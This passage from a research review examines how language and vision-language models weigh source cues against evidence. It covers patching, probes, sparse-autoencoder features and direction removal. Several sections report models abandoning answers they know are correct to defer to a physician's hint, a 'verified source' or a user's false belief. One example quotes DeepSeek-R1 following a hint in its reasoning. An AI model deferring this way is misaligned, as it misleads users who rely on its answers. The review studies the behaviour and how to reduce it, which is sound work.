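| 28 | 1.00 | +1.5 |

By layer 21, patching a single position changes the model's answer from No to Yes. This is much stronger evidence than the probe provides, because it shows that the answer depends on what the vector contains.

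Only where the curve rises is informative, because its two ends would look like this for almost any preference. In the first layers, the last position holds the end of the same question in both runs, so swapping the vectors changes very little. After the last layer, the answer depends on that one vector, so replacing it must reproduce the donor's score.

After a patch at layer 21, the last position in the National Enquirer run matches the Daily Mail run exactly. The National Enquirer's name can then affect the answer only through attention in later layers, which may still bring in information from other positions. A transfer of 0.85 therefore means that most of the relevant difference has already reached the last position, and that later layers supply the rest. The curve shows when information about the source reaches this position, where the model produces its answer. For this pair of outlets,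 most of it arrives between layers 18 and 21.

Liao and Cao make the stronger claim that credibility is "causally formed" at layers 19 to 21. This would be true if the model first combined the outlet's name with its reputation in those layers. But the same curve would appear if the model had combined them ten layers earlier, at the positions of the masthead, and only moved the result at layer 19.

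### How far to trust the patching curve

The main curve comes from one pair of outlets, one of which, the National Enquirer, scores far below all the others. Another set of patches by Liao and Cao, which compares changing the masthead with changing the content, suggests that the layer where transfer starts to rise depends on the pages. In that set, changing the masthead gave a transfer of 0.46 at layer 18, compared with 0.05 in the main curve. Transfer still rises late in both.

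*PatchLens* describes ordinary research practice as a sweep across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Liao and Cao swept the layers thoroughly but hardly varied the positions or prompt pairs. They followed the protocol of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which warns that different metrics and methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

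Patching in the opposite direction, from the National Enquirer into the Daily Mail, would also help. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a behaviour tests whether an activation is sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can give different numbers. The patch at layer 19 raised the recipient's score by about 2.25 units. If the reverse patch lowered the Daily Mail's score by 3.25 units (an invented figure), the extra unit would be an interaction, a part of the effect that depends on activations in the rest of the model.

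*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step. It ranked the heads by importance in each direction and compared the rankings. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differed by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996 in the original model. On a task with less similar prompts, it was 0.10 in a larger model. The paper also proved that the interaction shrinks as the two runs become more alike. The two newspaper pages differ only in a name, so the problem is probably small here, but only running the reverse patch would confirm that.

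Patching one place at a time has another limit that matters for editing a model. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, report that separate patches generally can't show whether a component that contributes +0.5 to an answer will still contribute +0.5 after an earlier component changes. In 171 of 185 test runs, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, by their measure, when they patched both places together. The error from ignoring this interaction may still be small in practice. In GPT-2 small, changing the earlier of two linked groups of heads altered the later group's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its usual size.

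### A second model with the same ancestor

Liao and Cao repeated the patching in InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model from a different developer that also has 28 layers. The transfer was zero at 57% of the network's depth, 0.48 at 64% and 0.53 at 68%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rise begins at layer 19, which is at 68% depth. They describe the models as two independently trained families and conclude that the mechanism generalises.

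But the models are not independent. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B as the base language model for InternVL3-8B. According to Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL also starts from Qwen2.5's trained weights. Their image encoders and later training differ, but the layers that Liao and Cao patched come from the same original network. The matching depth shows either that the pattern holds across two different ways of adding vision to Qwen2.5, or that both models inherited it. It is weak evidence about other model families. InternVL3-9B would have been a better test, since it was built on a different language model, InternLM3-8B.

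Work on a related effect in text models gives some reason to doubt that the depth is the same in every model. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical exam questions with a hint that a board-certified physician favoured a wrong answer. After each layer, they converted the last position's vector into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and looked for the layer from which the wrong answer stayed ahead. It was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B, or roughly 53%, 67% and 81% of the way through. The task and method differ from those used on the two vision models, so these results do not contradict the match between the vision models, but they suggest that an auditor should locate the effect separately in each model.

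### Splitting the vector into features

Patching replaces the whole vector at one position, including any information that has nothing to do with credibility. A sparse autoencoder can break the vector into smaller parts. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

vector ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

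Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. Liao and Cao trained an autoencoder on last-position vectors at layer 20. It has 28,672 possible features, with at most 32 active at once, and its reconstructions missed only 2.5% of the variance. Researchers hope that, with so few features active, each will stand for something a person can recognise.

One feature was active mainly for the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and its strength correlated with the credibility score at +0.745. Another was active for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror, with a correlation of −0.844. All the features together predicted the score perfectly. Liao and Cao rightly give this result little weight, because a perfect fit is expected with so many features.

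The individual correlations also need care because, with only eight outlets, a feature that detects a single name can look like a feature for credibility. A feature active only for the National Enquirer would have a correlation of −0.75 with the eight name scores. Liao and Cao do not state how many vectors they used to train the autoencoder. Their sets of images contain at most 396 each, far fewer than the number of features, so if they trained only on these, the features may fit those pages too closely.

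A better test is steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the low-credibility feature to New York Times pages lowered their score from +6.25 to +2.62. Adding the high-credibility feature to National Enquirer pages raised theirs from −4.81 to −3.19. The scores moved steadily as the multiple increased, so these directions can influence the answer, although neither outlet's verdict changed. The low-credibility direction also affected outlets outside the original eight, which would not be expected if it only detected one outlet's name.

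Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting points can produce different features, so Liao and Cao trained five autoencoders. From each, they took the feature most strongly correlated with the score, ignoring the sign. These correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 and averaged 0.81. In every run, high-reputation outlets ranked highest on one feature and low-reputation outlets ranked highest on an opposite feature, but the features were not identical across runs. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general division between trusted and distrusted outlets than for one particular credibility feature in the model.

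### Where the model may recognise the outlet

All these measurements concern the last position. Liao and Cao did not patch the positions that represent the part of the image containing the masthead.

Studies of other visual tasks suggest that this omission matters. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) patched the image positions, the question positions and the last position separately in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model had to name an object, patching the image positions changed its answer through most of the network, whereas patching the question positions had no effect at any layer. Information about the object's identity stayed at the image positions until attention moved it to the last position in the later layers. Patching only the last position would have shown a late rise much like the one for mastheads.

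When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question positions also carried the object's identity. The credibility prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", so information about the masthead might also pass through the question positions before reaching the last position.

Blocking a route shows what a model can do without it, but is a poor way to find out which route the model normally uses. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the image, the model still named simple shapes perfectly because it could get the same information through the text. Patching between two ordinary runs is a better guide to the model's usual route.

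Image information can be ready for use in a model's early layers. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), researchers copied activations from early layers of a 42-layer version of PaliGemma 2 directly into the last few. Copying them at the image positions raised the model's score for the answer by about 3.5 units, while copying them at the text positions lowered it by 16.7.

In text models, too, source cues can matter long before the answer forms. For Qwen3.5-27B, *Authority Bias in Language Models* fitted a direction at the position of the answer that a "verified source" had endorsed. Removing that direction at layer 5 cut the model's agreement with wrong endorsements by about 70 percentage points. Joswin and colleagues found no clear sign of the physician's influence until the later layers, but they looked at the last position. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results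 are not directly comparable, but both would make sense if a model processed the source early, at the position where it appears, and applied it to the answer much later.

The missing experiment for news pages is to patch only the masthead's positions, layer by layer, using many pairs of outlets on the same page design. If patching changed the score in the early layers but stopped working around layers 18 to 21, the information would be moving out of these positions around layers 18 to 21. A probe at the masthead's positions, tested on unfamiliar outlets, could then help show whether that information is the outlet's name or already a judgement of its credibility.

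The components that matter may also depend on how the question is worded, and Liao and Cao used only one wording for the patching. In their behavioural tests, replacing "credible" with "trust" in the question cut the range of scores from 10.92 to 3.30, and the new ranking of outlets correlated with the original at only 0.48.

The results also don't show how large current models handle sources. Liao and Cao ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a compressed 4-bit form on a single graphics card and did their patching in two models of about 8 billion parameters. Even at that size, models vary a lot. LLaVA-OV-7B, another open vision-language model, had a range of only 2.27 across the same outlets. These ranges aren't strictly comparable between models, but LLaVA-OV-7B's scores also followed the expected order of outlets less closely, so it may have a weaker preference to locate.

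## Why do source cues outweigh evidence the model can read?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B can tell when an article cites no named sources, yet it may still rate the page as credible if a trusted name is at the top. Researchers have proposed three explanations for results like this, each based partly on measurements inside models. Liao and Cao argue that the outlet's name and the article's evidence affect the answer in the same way, but the name has a larger effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026) argue in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that models respond to whether an analysis sounds rigorous and don't check whether its numbers are possible. Joswin and colleagues argue that an expert's opinion overwrites the correct answer inside the model.

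### A larger effect on the same answer

Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each of their six articles, with the same facts and nearly the same length. One version names its informants, cites public records and hedges carefully, while the other has red flags such as anonymous sources and sensational language. They put both versions under the mastheads of the four trusted outlets and the four tabloids, then asked the usual credibility question and a second one: "Does this article cite specific named sources, records, or figures?" The table gives the average log-odds of Yes.

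| Masthead and article | Credible source? | Cites named sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, well sourced | +4.87 | +2.17 |
| Trusted, red flags | +1.58 | −7.27 |
| Tabloid, well sourced | −1.00 | +2.40 |
| Tabloid, red flags | −4.21 | −6.99 |

On the credibility question, changing the masthead moves the score by 5.83 units on average, and changing the article moves it by 3.25. The ratio of the two is the Source-Override Index:

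index = effect of the source cue ÷ effect of the content = 5.83 ÷ 3.25 = 1.79

An index above 1 means the cue matters more than the evidence, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.41 to 2.36. On the question about citations, the article moves the score by 9.4 units and the masthead by less than 0.3, so the model can clearly detect the difference in sourcing. Liao and Cao conclude that the model reads the evidence well enough but gives more weight to the source's name.

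But the credibility question is about the outlet, and it would be fairer to ask the model whether the story is true. The model can give sourcing more weight when the task requires it. With a prompt to weigh only the article's evidence and ignore the outlet, the index fell to 0.05, and the effect of sourcing under a given outlet name rose from about 3.3 units to 8.0.

The model also seems to combine the two cues reasonably. Good sourcing adds 3.29 units under a trusted name and 3.21 under a tabloid name, so the gap between the names stays nearly constant, as it should under Bayes's rule. If there is a fault, it is in the size of the name's effect.

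That size depends on which outlets the experimenter picks. The BBC's name score in the main experiment is only 2.43 units above the Daily Mail's. Testing only those two outlets with the same articles would give an index of about 0.75, while testing only the New York Times and the National Enquirer would give about 3.4.

Liao and Cao ran the test on seven models and five kinds of cue:

| Cue | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-14B | LLaVA-OV-7B | SmolVLM-2B |
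|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | 3.44 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Web address | 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 1.33 | 3.13 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Byline | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Page format | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Expert quoted | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The outlet's name outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models, and its web address did so in four. Bylines and quoted experts did not outweigh the evidence in any model. Liao and Cao conclude that models defer to the identity of the outlet, not to signs of authority in general.

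The web addresses, however, contrasted more strongly than the bylines. The address was either nytimes.com or infowars.com, a conspiracy site whose name scored −11.1 in a separate test, far below any of the tabloids. The byline was either Bob Woodward, the Watergate reporter, or "a contributor", who has no reputation. A journalist known for inventing stories would have been a closer match for InfoWars.

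A high index can also reflect a weak response to content. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the highest index for names, but its scores for different outlets span only 3.87 units, compared with 10.90 for the 7B version. The smaller model probably has a weaker source preference and an even weaker response to sourcing.

To explain the override, Liao and Cao returned to activation patching, copying the last-position vector between pages that differed only in the masthead or only in the quality of the sourcing. Averaged over layers 19 to 21, the patch transferred nearly the same fraction of the score difference in both cases, 0.76 for mastheads and 0.75 for sourcing. The total difference was 10.4 units for mastheads and 3.6 for sourcing, so the patches moved the scores by roughly 7.9 and 2.7 units. They conclude that both kinds of information act through one shared mechanism and that the masthead outweighs the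 sourcing because it produces the larger difference.

The matching curves show that both kinds of information reach the last position over the same layers, though they could get there through different attention heads. Patching individual heads would show whether the same ones carry both. Some convergence is unavoidable, because everything that affects the answer must end up in a single score. An attempt to trace the override to particular sparse-autoencoder features was inconclusive.

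### How an analysis sounds

In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, a model joins a workplace message thread in which four sources disagree about a number, and it must give its own estimate. In one scenario, the number is a company's customer retention rate, and the sources are an analyst, a senior colleague, a bank and another company. Two more scenarios cover the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The experiment tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, in more than a million trials.

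The Source Preference Index, SPI, measures how far the model moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (analyst's figure − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources. In one case it was about 82% retention, the analyst said 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%. Taking the midpoint,

SPI = (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = −28.5 ÷ −33 = 0.86

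Sonnet moved 86% of the way to the analyst's figure. That could be justified, since the analyst described a study of 2,400 accounts and the senior colleague offered only an impression. But the analyst also reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should be about four points wide, more than 60 times the reported width. In its written reasoning, Sonnet described the interval as suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure "significant weight".

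Pradhan and Goley varied only how the analyst presented the figure. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare claim had little influence, and so did technical language that did not suit the task. A suitable method had much more influence, and valid statistics added to it. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones:

share of added pull = (SPI with impossible statistics − SPI with none) ÷ (SPI with valid statistics − SPI with none)

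For instance, if the method alone gave an SPI of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.57. A careful reader would give the impossible statistics no credit and might trust the analyst less for reporting them.

The models could often spot the flaws when they saw the analyst's claim alone and had to review it as statisticians. They identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. In the thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often endorsed the analyst even when they had questioned it.

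The three scenarios support different conclusions, though. This table shows the analyst's share of the sources' total influence on Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over every pattern of agreement in the thread. If every source had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Scenario | Flaw identified in solo review | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
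| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, the impossible interval gave the analyst no advantage beyond what the method had given, which is close to how a careful reader would respond. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, with shares of 44%, 66% and 44%. In the advertising scenario, Opus usually missed the flaw even when it saw the claim alone. The flaw was a p-value too small for an experiment in 14 regions, which takes specialist knowledge to recognise.

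The disease scenario provides the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's account. The impossible statistic was a correlation of 0.97, which replaced a valid 0.71. Opus almost always recognised the problem when reviewing alone, yet the impossible figure increased the analyst's influence in the thread. A higher correlation would be a good reason to trust the analyst if it were real.

The solo review also makes two changes at once, removing the other sources and switching the task from making an estimate to finding faults. Adding an instruction to the thread helps separate the effects of these changes. One prompt gave the model a checklist of relevant checks, such as whether a confidence interval fits the sample size. The table shows the SPI without and with the checklist when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

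| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
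| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that checklists produce general scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Checklists may have this effect because asking a model to look for faults seems to make it object to sound work too. In the solo reviews, all six models criticised every valid claim as well.

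The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, so it did help them discriminate, but it also caused some large and erratic shifts in overall trust. Not all of the results in the table fit "general scepticism". GPT-5.4 lost little trust in the valid statistics, and in Qwen and OLMo the checklist made the analyst more influential whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

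### What the models represent about the analysis

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, at the last position of the prompt in layer 8 of 64. They trained each probe in one scenario and tested it in another, so that it could not succeed by fitting to particular words. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing.

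Probes for telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56 in the thread, but 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim appeared alone. Pradhan and Goley infer that including several sources suppresses the validity signal.

A probe trained and tested within the retention scenario weakens that inference. It separated possible from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo (0.995), even in the thread. The information was therefore present at the last position, but not in a form that carried over to other kinds of impossible statistic.

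The scores for claims shown alone also count a perfectly reversed ranking as a success. A probe trained on the disease scenario ranked the retention claims in exactly the wrong order, an AUC of 0, but this counted as 1.00 in the average. A general detector of impossible statistics would rank claims in the same direction in both scenarios, so the probe may have responded to something simpler, such as the size of the numbers.

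Causal tracing, a variant of patching, tests whether the models use the wording. The researchers add noise to the analyst's text so that the estimate changes, restore the original activations at one place and layer, and measure how much of the original estimate returns. In Qwen, restoring the activations for the analyst's text brought back the estimate in the lower layers, and restoring those at the last position did so in the upper layers. The changeover came at around layers 46 to 52. Recovery at each layer was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics.

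This shows that the analyst's wording influences the estimate and that the model handles both versions in much the same way. The tracing is limited because Qwen had to answer without reasoning and the measure used only the first digit of its estimate. However, the main behavioural pattern appeared with reasoning on or off.

When other sources agreed with the analyst, the effect of the wording nearly disappeared. Pradhan and Goley describe this as a gate that consensus closes, but it may be partly arithmetic. If the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, the consensus is 46% and the analyst can move the estimate by 29 points. If the senior colleague and the bank say 85% and 82% instead, the consensus is about 71% and the analyst can move the estimate by only about four points. Any method of averaging would make the wording matter less in the second case. The researchers warn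 that SPI loses sensitivity as agreement grows, and they base their main comparisons on threads where the analyst is alone.

The source cue in this study is how the analyst's message is presented. The analyst's role stays the same throughout, and only the message changes. The researchers also varied whether a different source, the senior colleague, wrote as a superior or as a peer. This had no measurable effect, whereas a suitable method with valid statistics raised SPI by 0.445 on average. But the only sign of rank was a passing remark, such as a mention of a partners' meeting. The result doesn't show that a famous name would have no effect.

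The models seem to judge whether a method fits the question, which is relevant evidence, while often failing to check the accompanying numbers. Unsuitable jargon persuaded them very little, so they do not simply reward impressive language.

### Does an expert's opinion erase the right answer?

Joswin and colleagues gave models medical exam questions with four options, each followed by a hint that a person of a certain rank favoured a particular wrong option. The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and the wrong option was the same whichever person gave the hint. The researchers scored only the questions that a model answered correctly without a hint, so baseline accuracy was 100%. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. Hints from lower ranks had weaker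 effects, and the first-year student's hint changed very few answers.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Joswin and colleagues suggest the effect was small because those users vouched for themselves, often had expertise in an unrelated field, and described a level of skill instead of a recognised post. *Authority Bias in Language Models* also found a graded response to outside sources. In all five of its open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified source" changed the most.

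The logit lens, the layer-by-layer reading of the last position described earlier, shows at which layer the model's answer changes. In Gemma, the physician's hint made the probability of the correct letter fall sharply at layer 28 of 42, while the probability of the hinted letter rose sharply. Some crossover was certain, because this analysis used only questions where the hint had changed the answer, but the lens shows that it happens late.

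Joswin and colleagues then trained probes to read the correct letter from last-position activations in runs without a hint, and tested them on runs with one. Where Gemma had switched to the physician's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%. With four letters to choose from, a probe that found no information would be right about 25% of the time, so probes at 5% must be picking up something that points to a different letter. The researchers conclude that the hint "actively erased" the correct answer.

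A simpler explanation is that the probe has learned to read the letter the model is about to output. When the model answers correctly, that letter is also the correct one, so a probe trained on such runs could have learned to read either. A probe that reads the upcoming output will report B whenever the hint makes the model answer B, and its accuracy will be close to zero. The result shows that the last position changes from the correct letter to the hinted one, but not that the model has lost the information behind the correct letter.

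The hint cannot completely erase what the model computed about the right option from the question and the options, because it comes after them in the prompt. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so the activations at the question and the options are identical with and without the hint, in every layer, and remain available when the model answers.

Other studies suggest that what the model stores about the options includes some information about which one is correct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that activations at an option's letter partly reveal whether the previous option was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced the choice of letter to attention at the last position in one to three middle layers. Later layers then made that letter more probable. A hint could change which option the last position selects without changing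 what the model has stored about the options.

*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) similarly found that, in multiple-choice questions models got wrong, later layers overwrote a correct choice from the middle layers. A score computed inside the attention heads could still recover the right answer. Running the same analysis on the physician's hints would test the erasure claim directly.

Joswin and colleagues' examples of written reasoning also count against erasure. In one, Gemma correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine should be low in bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. In another, the reasoning itself changed, and Qwen3-8B attributed a caramel-like smell to the wrong disease to make the physician's answer fit.

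Larger reasoning models do this too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes long reasoning traces that reach the correct answer and then follow a hint instead. In one answer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "the professor's emphasis on (D) as the established answer overrides this inconsistency".

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports evidence that twelve open models register a false claim as false even when they agree with it. In each model, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements also responded most to a user's false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy on isolated statements, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model resist pressure, and the knowledge needed to judge a statement must be available elsewhere. However,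 the pressure in this study came from users, and *Authority Bias in Language Models* found that models process endorsements from users and sources in partly different ways.

*When Truth Is Overridden* gives a third description, in which the correct answer never gains a strong lead. But in that study the user's opinion came before the question, so it could affect how the model processed the question and every option. The order of the text may explain why the correct answer failed to form in this study but formed and then disappeared in another.

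The change at the last position can fairly be called overwriting, but calling it erasure would require evidence from the rest of the prompt, most of which the hint cannot have changed.

### Do the explanations conflict?

The studies use "evidence" to mean different things. The two versions of each article in Liao and Cao's test differ only in attribution and tone, so what they call content is close to what Pradhan and Goley call presentation. Liao and Cao compare a name with presentation, while Pradhan and Goley compare presentation with the validity of the numbers. Both results could hold in one model, which would give names more weight than tone and tone more weight than valid numbers, but nobody has tested all three together.

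A model may also represent sounding like an expert and being called one in similar ways. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compared activations for correct answers written in an expert's style and in a novice's, with no mention of who wrote them. Subtracting the difference from a model's activations made the model defer less to people described as experts.

The layers offer little help in choosing between the explanations, since the last position has to become decisive eventually under any of them.

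The accounts of Liao and Cao and of Joswin and colleagues make different predictions about confident answers. If a hint adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the wrong option, a model that is very sure of the right option should still choose it. If the hint overwrites the answer, the model's initial confidence should matter little. The table uses invented numbers, with a hint worth four units. Positive values favour the right option.

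| Log-odds without a hint | With a hint that adds to the score | With a hint that overwrites it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | −3 |
| +5 | +1 | −3 |
| +8 | +4 | −3 |

Joswin and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the answer letters, so their existing data could probably settle this. If the questions on which models resisted the physician's hint were mostly those they had been surest about before seeing it, the models may be adding the hint to the other evidence and giving it a large weight, as with the masthead.

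*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) varied both speaker and wording by attributing equally empty statements, in either New Age or physics vocabulary, to a scientist or a spiritual leader. With the New Age wording, people rated the scientist as more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. In ten of twelve combinations of model and question format, models instead preferred the spiritual leader, and the physics wording moved the preference back towards the scientist. The effect of a speaker's identity depended on whether the words suited the speaker, which a test of either cue alone would have missed.

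A decisive experiment would add a third factor, whether the claim is true or at least possible. Researchers would attribute each claim to a trusted or a distrusted source, with or without a description of a suitable method, and with possible or impossible numbers, then ask the same model whether the claim is true. They could then patch the positions of the name, the method and the numbers separately, layer by layer. If changing the numbers altered activations at their own positions but not at the last position, the model would be failing to use the numbers to check the claim. If the information reached the last position and the name still decided the answer, the name would be outweighing it.

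## Can removing an internal direction reduce a source preference?

Telling a model that a trusted source has endorsed an answer changes the model's activations. If the change is similar across prompts, researchers can estimate it as a direction and remove it while the model runs. This has reduced deference to sources in several open models, but by very different amounts.

### From two averages to an edit

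To fit a direction, researchers usually run many prompts with the source label and many without it, record the activations at one layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average with the label − average without it) ÷ length of that difference

Dividing the difference between the average activations by its length makes v one unit long. For example, if activations with only two numbers each average (4, 5) with a "verified source" note and (1, 1) without it, the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8).

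Steering by an amount a turns an activation vector h into

h′ = h + a·v

Direction removal instead measures how far h extends along v, which is the dot product h·v, and subtracts that much:

h′ = h − a(h·v)v

Setting a = 1 removes the entire component along v. For the average with the note, h = (4, 5), so h·v = 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the result is (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

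| | Average with note | Average without note |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (4, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Steering, a = −5 | (1, 1) | (−2, −3) |
| Direction removal, a = 1 | (0.16, −0.12) | (0.16, −0.12) |

Steering shifts every prompt by the same amount, so the averages for prompts with and without a note stay as far apart as before. Removing the direction makes the two averages identical, without anyone having to identify which prompts contain a note. But it also changes the prompts without a note, which normally have a component of 1.4 units along v.

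Removing a direction at one layer may not last, because later layers can add it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model.

A developer can make full removal at every layer permanent by editing the weights. Each component that writes to the residual stream multiplies some internal vector c by a matrix W and adds the result, Wc. The developer replaces W with

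W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

Here I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and multiplying a vector by vvᵀ gives its part along v. The edited component adds Wc − (v·Wc)v. Since v·v = 1, the dot product of this vector with v is v·Wc − v·Wc = 0, so it has no part along v. In the example, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (4, 5) gives (0.16, −0.12) again.

The residual stream is a sum of these additions, so if none of them has a component along v, the stream has none either. The edit must therefore cover every matrix that writes to the stream and any constants that a component adds. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these matrices as the token and position embedding matrices and the output matrices of the two steps in each layer. For a single component, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse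 under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that editing the matrix and projecting its output give identical values throughout the network.

Removing the direction at every layer matches the weight edit only when the removal is complete. With a = 0.5, removal at every layer would halve an early contribution again at each later layer, whereas the weight edit would halve it once.

No published study appears to have used a weight edit to correct a source preference. The closest is *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), which aims to make models less likely to follow instructions to state falsehoods or sexist views. It uses a different kind of edit, built from as few as 25 pairs of prompts. These edits carried over to new prompt formats more reliably than steering at one layer, but some also affected general ability and responses to legitimate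 requests for fiction. The experiments on source preferences all change activations while the model runs, so the effects of making those changes permanent are unknown.

### Separating sources from users

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether Ophelia is a moon of Uranus or Saturn. A "verified source" note endorsing the wrong answer changed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the models, but only 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

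Following a verified source can be reasonable. OLMo-3.1-32B got 53% of the questions wrong without a note, which is no better than tossing a coin. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model that is guessing should defer to the source. It is harder to justify GPT-5.4 changing 45% of its correct answers, since it got only 8% of the questions wrong without a note.

Kumar and Chopra then fitted three directions in open models. The source direction is the average difference between prompts in which a verified source endorses the wrong answer and prompts with no endorsement. The user direction is calculated the same way, except that the endorsement comes from a user who claims to be "a domain expert". The third direction, a control, separates the model's usual assistant persona from other roles it can play. They removed each direction in full at one layer and measured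 how often the model gave the endorsed wrong answer. The table shows the change in that rate in percentage points.

| Model | Source direction removed: agreement with sources | Source direction removed: agreement with users | User direction removed: agreement with sources | User direction removed: agreement with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
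| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. Removing the assistant direction changed no result by more than three points. A correction aimed at flattery of users would therefore leave most of the deference to sources.

The separation is much less clean in OLMo-3.1. Removing the source direction lowered agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. A related run suggests that, before the edit, this model followed wrong sources about 88% of the time and wrong users about 66%. If so, removing the source direction reduced how often it followed wrong sources by roughly 73% and wrong users by roughly 56%, which looks more like a general reduction in deference.

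The geometry makes these results surprising. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The source and user directions have cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, so they are almost parallel. If two directions have cosine c, removing one leaves this fraction of the other's length:

√(1 − c²)

If the source and user directions have a cosine of 0.95, the part of the source direction that the user direction does not share is √(1 − 0.9025), or about 31%, of its length. In GPT-OSS, where the cosine is 0.995, it is only 10%. Removing the user direction in GPT-OSS should eliminate nearly all of the average change that a source note produces, yet agreement with sources fell by only 9.4 points, compared with 77.5 when the source direction was removed. Most of the effect must depend on the small part that the two directions do not share.

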